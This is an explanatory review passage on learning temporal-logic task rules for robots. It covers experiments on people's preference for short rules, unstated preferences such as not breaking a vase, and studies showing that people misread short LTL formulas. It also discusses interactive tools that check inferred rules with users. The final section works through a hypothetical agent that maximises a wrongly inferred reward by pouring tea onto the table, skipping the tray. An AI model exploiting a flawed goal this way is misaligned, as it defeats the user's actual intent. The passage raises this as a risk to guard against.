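A preference for the smallest formula would suit human intent if people's rules were short in the same language. Psychologists have tested whether people find short rules easier to learn and remember. They measured length in languages that overlap only partly with LTL, so the results vary in how strongly they support preferring small LTL formulas.

### Concepts with short formulas are easier to learn

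In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) taught 215 people to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas had three or four features, such as the size or shading of the nucleus, and each feature had two possible values. A screen showed all the possible amoebas together for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species in the upper half and the rest in the lower half. People then classified the amoebas one at a time from memory. The experiments covered 41 logically different types of species.

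Feldman measured a rule's length by counting the feature conditions in its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has four. People made more mistakes with longer formulas. They also did worse when the species contained most of the amoebas rather than a minority, although a rule and its opposite have the same length. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in performance.

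This language is LTL without the temporal operators, and an amoeba is in effect a trace with one step. If a negated proposition counts as one node, a formula with L conditions has 2L − 1 nodes. Feldman's result therefore directly supports formula size as a measure of difficulty, but only for rules about a single moment. In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but its domain restricted, and asked how far the result would generalise.

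Finding the shortest formula is hard here too, so Feldman used heuristic methods, which failed to find it in two of the best-known cases. The table shows the six types of species with three features (a, b and c) and four members.

| Type | Rule | Difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | not-a | Easiest | 1 | 1 |
| II | (a and b) or (not-a and not-b) | Second | 4 | 4 |
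| III | (not-a and not-c) or (not-b and c) | Equal with IV and V | 6 | 4 |
| IV | (not-b and not-c) or (not-a and (not-b or not-c)) | Equal with III and V | 6 | 5 |
| V | (not-a and (not-b or not-c)) or (a and b and c) | Equal with III and IV | 6 | 6 |
| VI | An even number of a, b and c hold | Hardest | 10 | 10 |

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) gives the shorter formula for type III. Feldman's formula lengths match the order of difficulty exactly, but the true minimum lengths don't, because they make type III as short as type II, though people find type II easier. Six types are not much evidence, but they don't suggest that people find the shortest formula themselves.

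Feldman's participants also never had to choose between rules with different meanings, because they saw every amoeba with its label, so all the rules that fitted were equivalent. The experiments measured how well people grasp and remember a rule. A learner that sees only a few traces may have to choose between rules that fit those traces but differ in meaning.

### Choosing between rules that fit

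*The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* proposes that people infer the simplest category consistent with the examples, which is what an exact learner does. Goodman and colleagues tested a softer version against earlier experiments in which people saw only some of the objects. In one, people learned to sort nine objects with four features into two categories, then classified seven new objects. A rule about a single feature correctly sorts seven of the nine, while a rule with four conditions sorts all nine.

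In Goodman and colleagues' Bayesian model, a rule is a list of alternatives, each of which joins conditions with "and". A rule's prior probability falls roughly exponentially with its length. Each example the rule gets wrong then divides its probability by e^b, where b is the model's main adjustable number. The four-condition rule starts out tens of thousands of times less probable than the single-feature rule. It becomes the more probable of the two only if each mistake divides the single-feature rule's probability by roughly 200, which requires a b above 5.

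The model fit people's answers best at b = 1, where each mistake makes a rule only 2.7 times less probable and single-feature rules are the most probable. At this setting, it explained 98% of the variation in the average answers. People behaved as if they preferred a short rule with two exceptions to a longer rule with none. Even after training, they put some of the nine objects in the right category only about 60% of the time. An exact learner, which has to fit every example, cannot return a rule with exceptions.

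This changed with more training in another experiment, where two features each predicted the category fairly well and a combination of two others predicted it perfectly. People relied on the single features at first and on the combination later. The model fitted their early answers best with b = 1 and their final answers best with b = 7. So evidence can outweigh people's preference for short rules, as it did in the Bayesian calculation for the tea rule.

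Goodman and colleagues also think that each person holds only one or a few rules, drawn at random according to their probability. If so, two people can learn different rules from the same examples, and no method that returns one formula for those examples can match both people.

The good fit does not prove that people use rules. A rival model that compares new objects with remembered ones explained 96% of the variation in the task with nine objects, though it has at least four adjustable parameters. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most contemporary theories of concept learning relied on stored examples.

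### Memory for sequences

None of these experiments involved time. The nearest evidence on temporal rules comes from *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021), which reports five experiments with 121 people in total. Participants heard a sequence of high and low tones eight times, then had to press a key whenever a later repetition contained a wrong tone.

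The researchers described each sequence in a small language with the instructions "stay on the same tone", "change tone" and "repeat n times". Repetitions can contain other repetitions. Each repetition adds the number of digits in n to the length of the description, so repeating something eight times adds no more than repeating it twice. The complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest description.

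For ten sequences of 16 tones, complexity correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings of how complex the sequences were, and at 0.98 with a combined measure of slowness and errors. With 12 tones, these correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.63. With six tones, complexity no longer predicted performance once the researchers left out the sequence of six identical tones, probably because people can remember six tones without compressing them. The effect also appeared for sequences of eight coloured patterns on a screen. Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) followed up the work in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*.

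Each description in Planton and colleagues' language fits exactly one sequence, whereas a task rule in LTL normally accepts many. Their language also has counted repetition, which LTL lacks. The table shows how much this affects the length of a description for four of the sequences. In it, a and b are the two tones, "iff" means "exactly when" and counts as one operator, and X⁸ stands for eight X's in a row. Among sequences of 16 tones, each formula is true only of the one in its row.

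| Sequence | Complexity for Planton and colleagues | LTL formula | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, eight times | 6 | G(a iff X b) | 5 |
| aabb, four times | 6 | G(a iff X² b) | 6 |
| aaaabbbb, twice | 6 | G(a iff X⁴ b) | 8 |
| Eight a's, then eight b's | 6 | G(a iff X⁸ b) | 12 |

People did about equally well on all four sequences, as expected from their equal complexities, but the LTL formulas more than double in size. A cleverer formula could not remove the difference, because any LTL formula needs at least seven X's to distinguish eight a's and eight b's from seven a's and nine b's. The formula for the last sequence therefore has at least eight nodes. For example, a rule that a robot must stir exactly eight times is simple by the human measure but long in LTL.

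The shortest description that keeps runs of the same item whole predicted performance better than the overall shortest description did, and better than six measures from other researchers. For the sequence ABBAAB, the overall shortest description treats it as AB, BA, AB and has a complexity of 5. But this splits the two B's and the two A's, which people probably hear as groups. The shortest description that keeps those groups whole has a complexity of 9.

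Planton and colleagues doubt that people could search all the possible descriptions of a sequence, since 16 tones can have tens of thousands. They suggest that people first group identical tones and then look for repetitions among the groups. If so, people resemble heuristic learners more than exact ones, and running an exact learner for hours to remove the last unnecessary node may bring it no closer to the rule a person uses.

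### Conditions that go without saying

In all these experiments, participants had to learn a rule that the experimenter chose, whereas someone who gives a robot a task chooses the rule themselves. A cook may want all twelve steps of a fiddly recipe, however hard they are for anyone else to remember. Ease of learning is therefore only indirect evidence about what people intend.

People also leave out conditions that they take for granted. Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to say that it should not break the vase on the way. In LTL, her instruction is "F door", which has two nodes, and her full rule is "F door and G not-broken", which has six. Shah and colleagues compare such omissions to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI that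 a description of an action has to specify everything that stays the same as well as what changes.

Their solution uses the state of the room as evidence. Alice has been living there, so if she did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. Suppose a careless person has a 10% chance of breaking it each day. The vase then has a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of surviving 30 days. If a careful person never breaks it, the vase is about 24 times as likely to be intact after 30 days with a careful person as with a careless one.

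The algorithm represents preferences as weights on features such as "number of broken vases". For any set of weights, it calculates the probability of the present state by adding up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have produced it, assuming that she usually, but not always, chooses good actions. It then looks for the weights that make the present state most probable and combines them with the explicit instruction.

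The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds and compared it with other methods, including one that penalises every change to the scene.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Inference from the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A fragile toy train that keeps moving | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instruction | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
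| A train that needs a battery, which the instruction omits | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase far from Alice's own path | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the robot that penalises change immediately breaks the train to keep it in place. In the last test, inference from the scene fails because Alice would never have gone near the vase, so its survival is no evidence of her preferences. The method did avoid this vase when it was not given Alice's starting position, because some of her possible paths would have crossed it.

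A learner of LTL rules can treat the intact vase as evidence for "never break the vase" without seeing a run in which the robot breaks it and does everything else right. An exact learner would need such a run.

But Alice is a simulation, so these tests do not show how much real people leave unsaid. Wanna and colleagues found that negation was rare in the robot commands they audited, which suggests that people leave a lot unsaid. Rohin Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm a full model of how the world works and a list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) presents a method that does without some of this information. The method learns to simulate backwards from an observed state, and it recovered fairly good behaviour for simulated robots from a small number of states.

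The state of the world can also be misleading about what people want. The same paper gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot would be wrong to conclude that Bob prefers the mess, and it would be hard to infer from the room how clean he wants it.

These unstated conditions lengthen a rule more in some languages than in others. If ordinary household care were assumed by default, Alice's full rule would be as short as her instruction. LTL has no such default, so each condition she takes for granted adds a clause.

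### Showing is different from doing

People can convey some of these conditions when they know someone is trying to learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) give the example of a cook teaching a beginner to cook chicken, who might wash their hands with exaggerated care after touching the raw meat to make clear that this step matters.

Their first experiment had 60 participants, who moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the correct goal, and the other half had to show a partner which goal was correct. For two of the goals, one direct path was clearer than the other. For example, a player who goes right and then up seems at first to be heading for the goal in the lower right corner, but going up first avoids this. Out of three trials for each of these goals, participants who had to show a partner the goal took the clearer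 path 1.82 times on average, and the others took it 1.05 times.

In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, knowing which colours were safe and which were dangerous. Those only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it visited more of the safe colours and often went back and forth over them. People showing the task returned to an earlier position 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

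The researchers model this as choosing a path in proportion to

(the probability that an observer would infer the right rule from the path)^α,

where a larger α means a more careful teacher. The observer in the model assumes that the person is merely doing the task. Even a standard learning algorithm that makes this assumption recovered the rewards more accurately from people who were showing.

That algorithm had an easier task because Ho, Littman and colleagues let it infer only that a coloured tile was harmless or bad, not that it was desirable. It therefore could not mistake a detour over purple tiles for a wish to visit them. Learners that look for surprising behaviour, such as the one that inferred the drying rule from a detour, can make this mistake. A teacher's detour may mean only that something is allowed, and the path alone may not show whether it is allowed or desired.

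In ordinary life, the way someone demonstrates a task often helps with this. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) describe how a parent teaching a child to tie shoes moves slowly, exaggerates, and pauses at or repeats the key actions. The child can use these cues to tell the essential steps from the incidental ones. A robot may lose these cues before learning begins. If its software starts a new step only when some proposition changes, a slow, careful demonstration produces the same trace as a quick one, apart from any repeated actions.

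Words may convey such distinctions better than demonstrations, which were less likely to convey nuanced information in a teaching game that *Show or Tell?* reports. But when teacher and learner perceived different things in that game, teaching by language suffered more than teaching by demonstration. A robot that lacks a proposition for "upright cup" is like a learner who perceives less than the teacher.

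### How much this supports the smallest formula

The experiments provide good evidence that people moderately prefer simple rules, with some tolerance for exceptions, when simplicity is measured in a language where repetition adds little length. They support a preference for small LTL formulas mainly where LTL coincides with ordinary logic, as in a condition on a single step. The support is weaker for temporal rules, because formula size no longer corresponds to how difficult people find a rule once it involves counting.

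There is no comparable support for always returning the smallest formula that fits. People seem to settle for descriptions that are short but not minimal, and the rule they want a robot to follow includes conditions they never thought to mention. A learner is more likely to recover those conditions if it considers the state of the room and how the person demonstrates the task, as well as the size of the formula.

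## Can a person notice that an inferred rule is wrong?

If a learner returns F G p for the tea task, where p means pouring, the mistake does little harm as long as the person reads the formula, sees that it omits the tray and rejects it. Readability is one of the main arguments for small formulas, but someone can read the three symbols of F G p without realising which runs the formula permits.

Researchers have rarely checked whether people understand the formulas that learners produce. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than the authors interpreted the formulas.

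### Misreadings of short formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying errors in linear temporal logic (LTL) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing it in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. They had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then used the wrong answers to design a survey. Three more groups translated short formulas into English, translated English sentences into LTL, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. The student participants were taking a course in applied logic, and the participants who were researchers had all come across LTL before.

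| Group | Wrong from LTL to English | Wrong from English to LTL | Trace answers showing a misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% | 12% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% | 3% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% | 14% |

The last column leaves out errors with no identifiable misconception behind them, so it may make judging traces look easier than it was. Writing LTL was clearly harder than reading it, so a user who spots an error and corrects the formula by hand may well introduce another.

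Even very short formulas misled people. One example was the six-node formula "R implies X X X R", where R means that a red light is on. It means only that if the light is on at step one of the trace, it is on at step four. Several researchers and students read it as a rule about every step, as if it began with G ("always"). Adding G would have given the formula that meaning and made it one node longer.

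Some students also read a bare proposition as if it began with "eventually". After two tea traces, an exact learner returned the formula t, which requires the robot to place the tray at step one. A reader who makes this mistake would read t as "the robot places the tray at some point", which is true of the task, and would therefore approve a wrong rule.

Students had the most trouble with "until" when judging traces. About half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of believing that "a U b" can be true even if b never happens. They would probably think that the ordering clause, not-p U t, allows the robot to do nothing.

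In four trace answers, students misread the formula F G p by treating "F G red" as if the light had to stay on from the first time it came on. Someone who reads F G p this way would think it forbids pouring, stopping to place the tray and pouring again. Gupta and colleagues describe a related tendency. A designer who sees a sequence that alternates between q and p and then ends in a row of p's may conclude that the system "eventually settles in p", although a shorter explanation is that the sequence ends with p. Over finite traces, F G p means only that the sequence ends with p.

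Greenman and colleagues also asked about a rule that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the rule. They suspect a kind of confirmation bias, and think asking for one trace that satisfies the rule and one that violates it might have prevented the error.

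### Checking everything a rule allows

Siu and colleagues tested this harder skill. They showed 62 people a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a rule for the blue team's movements. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles LTL but adds numerical measurements and time limits. Participants had to decide whether the rule was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win, whether it allowed blue to lose, or whether no plan could obey it. Each person judged 30 rules after instruction and practice questions with feedback.

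The average score was 45%. Half of the rules were valid, so approving every rule would have scored about 50%. Participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but they usually misjudged rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Their accuracy also did not depend significantly on a rule's length or depth of nesting, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on more complex rules. The rules had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment does not show how well people would check a rule as short as F G p. It also gives little reason to expect that removing a node or two from a longer rule would help anyone check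 it.

People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 people who knew the field well were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

A follow-up experiment at the same laboratory gave 55 people a similar task with only two answers. Some participants had to draw runs that obeyed each rule before judging it, with or without feedback on whether the runs did obey it. Their accuracy was 67% with feedback and 66% without, compared with 62% for people who simply answered. These differences were not significant, although drawing the runs roughly doubled the time people spent.

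Judging a single trace seems easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace answers from Greenman and colleagues' survey and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. Even in the survey, people had the most difficulty with traces that violated the formula.

### Do English and pictures help?

The obvious remedy is to translate the formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models write a brief explanation that links each part of a formula to the wording of the original requirement. The paper also discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. These aids can explain what the symbols mean, but the English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment did that too.

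English words also introduce ambiguities. In Greenman and colleagues' 2021 survey, students used a language that calls the X operator "after", and its everyday meaning misled some of them. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for the 2022 survey, which seems to have helped.

Example behaviours may be more useful than a paraphrase. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example behaviours of a formula so that the person who wrote it can check them against what they meant. The researchers reported that it helped them with their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, even though they already knew logic well, but they did not test this in a controlled comparison.

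*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence about beginners. People without training in logic used an interface to ask questions, expressed in LTL over finite traces, about an agent's behaviour, and they understood the results accurately. Some had trouble with the syntax for constraints, and many needed time to explore the interface. But asking whether an agent ever does something is easier than checking that a rule permits nothing bad.

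### Asking about a run instead of a formula

A person who cannot check a formula may still be able to judge a run of the task. Suppose the learner is choosing between F G p and the intended rule, (not-p U t) and F p and G not-s, where p means pouring, t means placing the tray and s means spilling. The learner looks for a trace on which the two disagree, such as {p}{t}{p}, in which the robot pours, places the tray and pours again.

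F G p is true of this trace, because the robot is pouring at step three and there is no later step. The tea rule is false of it, because its ordering clause forbids pouring before the tray arrives, and the robot pours at step one while the tray arrives at step two. The user sees only the run, perhaps as an animation, and says that it is unacceptable. This answer eliminates F G p. If the user had approved the run, that would have eliminated the tea rule instead.

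| Run | F G p | Tea rule | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {t}{p} | True | True | No |
| {p} | True | False | Yes |
| {p}{t}{p} | True | False | Yes |
| {t}{p}{} | False | True | Yes |
| {t}{p, s} | True | False | Yes |

The one-step run {p} is the quickest to judge, but rejecting it does not always eliminate the most rivals. The formula F(t and F p), which requires pouring with or after the tray, also fits the original four tea traces. It is false of {p}, so it still fits the user's answers if they reject that run. Rejecting the longer run {p}{t}{p} eliminates both this formula and F G p, because both are true of it.

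Roy and Huang's learner presents such questions to the user. In the delivery example, it switches to the intended rule when the user rejects a run in which the robot picks up twice before delivering. It can also present plain-language questions about whether anything happens that should not, whether something required is missing, or whether events come in the wrong order.

In Roy and Huang's experiments, a simulated teacher answered all the questions and never mislabelled a run. People would sometimes make mistakes, and this learner discards every formula that contradicts a label, so one wrong answer can permanently remove the right rule. If a person mislabels 2% of runs at random, there is about a 65% chance that all 21 or so labels for a seven-node rule are right. If they mislabel 5%, the chance is about 34%. Roy and Huang plan a future study with people and noisy labels.

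The runs can also become tedious to judge. In the simulated environments, some wrong hints conflicted with the intended rule only on runs of 14 to 26 steps. A real robot's runs may have thousands of steps, and a person would have to review them all unless the software showed only those at which something relevant changes.

### Combining a demonstration with an explanation

A learner needs fewer questions if the user also describes the task. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, a tool that starts from one demonstration and a sentence. For example, the user asks a simulated robot to take one red item from a certain square and steers it there. The tool generates a few candidate rules, such as taking any item from the square or taking every red item there.

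To choose between candidate rules, LtlTalk can change the room as well as the robot's run. It shows a room where the square contains only a green triangle, which the robot picks up. The user rejects this, so "any item" is wrong. In the next room, the robot takes one of two red items and the user accepts, so "every red item" is also wrong.

LtlTalk makes its own negative examples, so the user never has to demonstrate a mistake. It assumes that every action in the demonstration is necessary, so a run that stops early or leaves out an action counts as a negative example.

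Gavran and colleagues tested the tool on ten tasks they wrote themselves, running each five times. It recovered the intended rule in 38 of the 50 runs and needed 2.4 questions on average. Without questions, its top candidate would have been right in only 15 runs. When they removed the assumption about stopping early, successes fell to 16. In all 38 successful runs, the intended rule was among the tool's five initial candidates. It was missing from the list in the other 12, so the questions could not help.

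In one failure, LtlTalk inferred a rule that was short and consistent with the demonstration, but wrong. The task was to get one item from each of two places, in either order. The demonstration happened to visit them in a certain order, and LtlTalk inferred that the order was required. The wrong rule had size 3 and the intended rule size 5. The wrong rule was shorter because the tool has "before" as a basic operator. In standard LTL operators, the wrong rule would have six nodes and the intended one would still have five. The tool missed the intended rule even when Gavran and colleagues raised the size limit enough to include it, but found it after a second demonstration.

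A person given a fuller explanation still needs to check examples. In Gupta and colleagues' login example, the search step corrected the language model's "eventually" to "always", but it also put a second "always" inside the first. As a result, the user has to be active, logging out or timed out at every step from a login onwards.

Suppose a user logs in, logs out at the next step and does nothing at the third. The designer's explanation, that users stay logged in until they log out or the session expires, allows this. The corrected formula rules it out, because none of the three conditions holds at the third step. A designer could easily overlook the extra "always" in the formula but would probably notice that the software had rejected an ordinary session.

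### What happens when people do the teaching

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) tested a system of this kind with real users, who taught a robot to set a dinner table. The robot learns from demonstrations, then performs the task and asks the user whether the result is acceptable. It assigns a probability to each candidate rule and chooses the run whose acceptability is most uncertain.

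In a small example, the robot is sure that it must place the bowl and must not place the fork. It gives a probability of 0.3 to a rule that also requires placing the plate before the bowl, and 0.7 to a rule without this condition. Placing the plate and then the bowl would satisfy both rules, and placing the fork would break both, so asking the teacher about either run would not help the robot tell which rule is right. Placing the bowl first is acceptable with probability 0.7, and the teacher's verdict on that run would settle whether the order matters.

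When an approved run satisfies a rule, each extra clause doubles the rule's likelihood, as in the earlier dinner-table study. When a rule with N clauses correctly excludes a rejected run, it gets a weight proportional to 2^N / (2^N − 1), which is 2 for one clause, 1.14 for three and almost exactly 1 for 12. A rejection therefore gives little evidence about the number of clauses, but strong evidence against any rule that permits the run.

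In the user study, the average similarity between what the robot learned and the intended rule was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92). Ordinary teaching can therefore convey most of a rule, but this average does not measure the share of users whose rule the robot got completely right.

In *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020) measured whether non-experts could teach temporal tasks by giving feedback. More than half of the participants trained every mission in the experiment. The method also did better than the alternatives when the feedback contained mistakes, which is important for any system that relies on people's verdicts.

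### When the wrong rule becomes the goal

If nobody notices the error, a robot may use the inferred rule as its goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if F G p is true of its run, loses 0.01 for each step, and can end the run at any step. Getting the tray onto the table takes 20 steps, and pouring takes one.

| Behaviour | Steps | F G p | Tea rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the tray, pours, ends the run | 21 | True | True | 0.79 |
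| Pours at once, ends the run | 1 | True | False | 0.99 |
| Pours, places the tray, pours again, ends the run | 22 | True | False | 0.78 |
| Places the tray, pours, puts the teapot down | 22 | False | True | −0.22 |

By this measure, the best of the four behaviours is to pour the tea straight onto the table, and the worst is to serve it properly and then put the teapot down. If every run lasted exactly 50 steps, speed would no longer matter, but the agent could still pour before placing the tray, as long as it was pouring at step 50.

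The person's own demonstrations might never show that the inferred rule is wrong. If they always placed the tray first and stopped recording while they were still pouring, F G p would be true of every demonstration. The reward would not show the error either, since it rises from 0.79 to 0.99 when the agent stops using the tray.

Imagining a run that goes well is a poor way to check a rule, because training pushes the agent towards whichever permitted run takes the least effort. A better strategy, used by one participant in the follow-up to Siu and colleagues' experiment, is to imagine that the robot is trying to lose.

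A robot can also reduce the risk by planning for all the rules it considers probable, as the robot in Shah and colleagues' system does when no teacher is available. If it considered both F G p and the tea rule plausible, it could satisfy both by placing the tray, pouring without spilling and ending the run while still pouring. But trying to satisfy many candidates can constrain the robot more than the person intended. In this example, it would not put the teapot down until someone told it that {t}{p}{} was acceptable.
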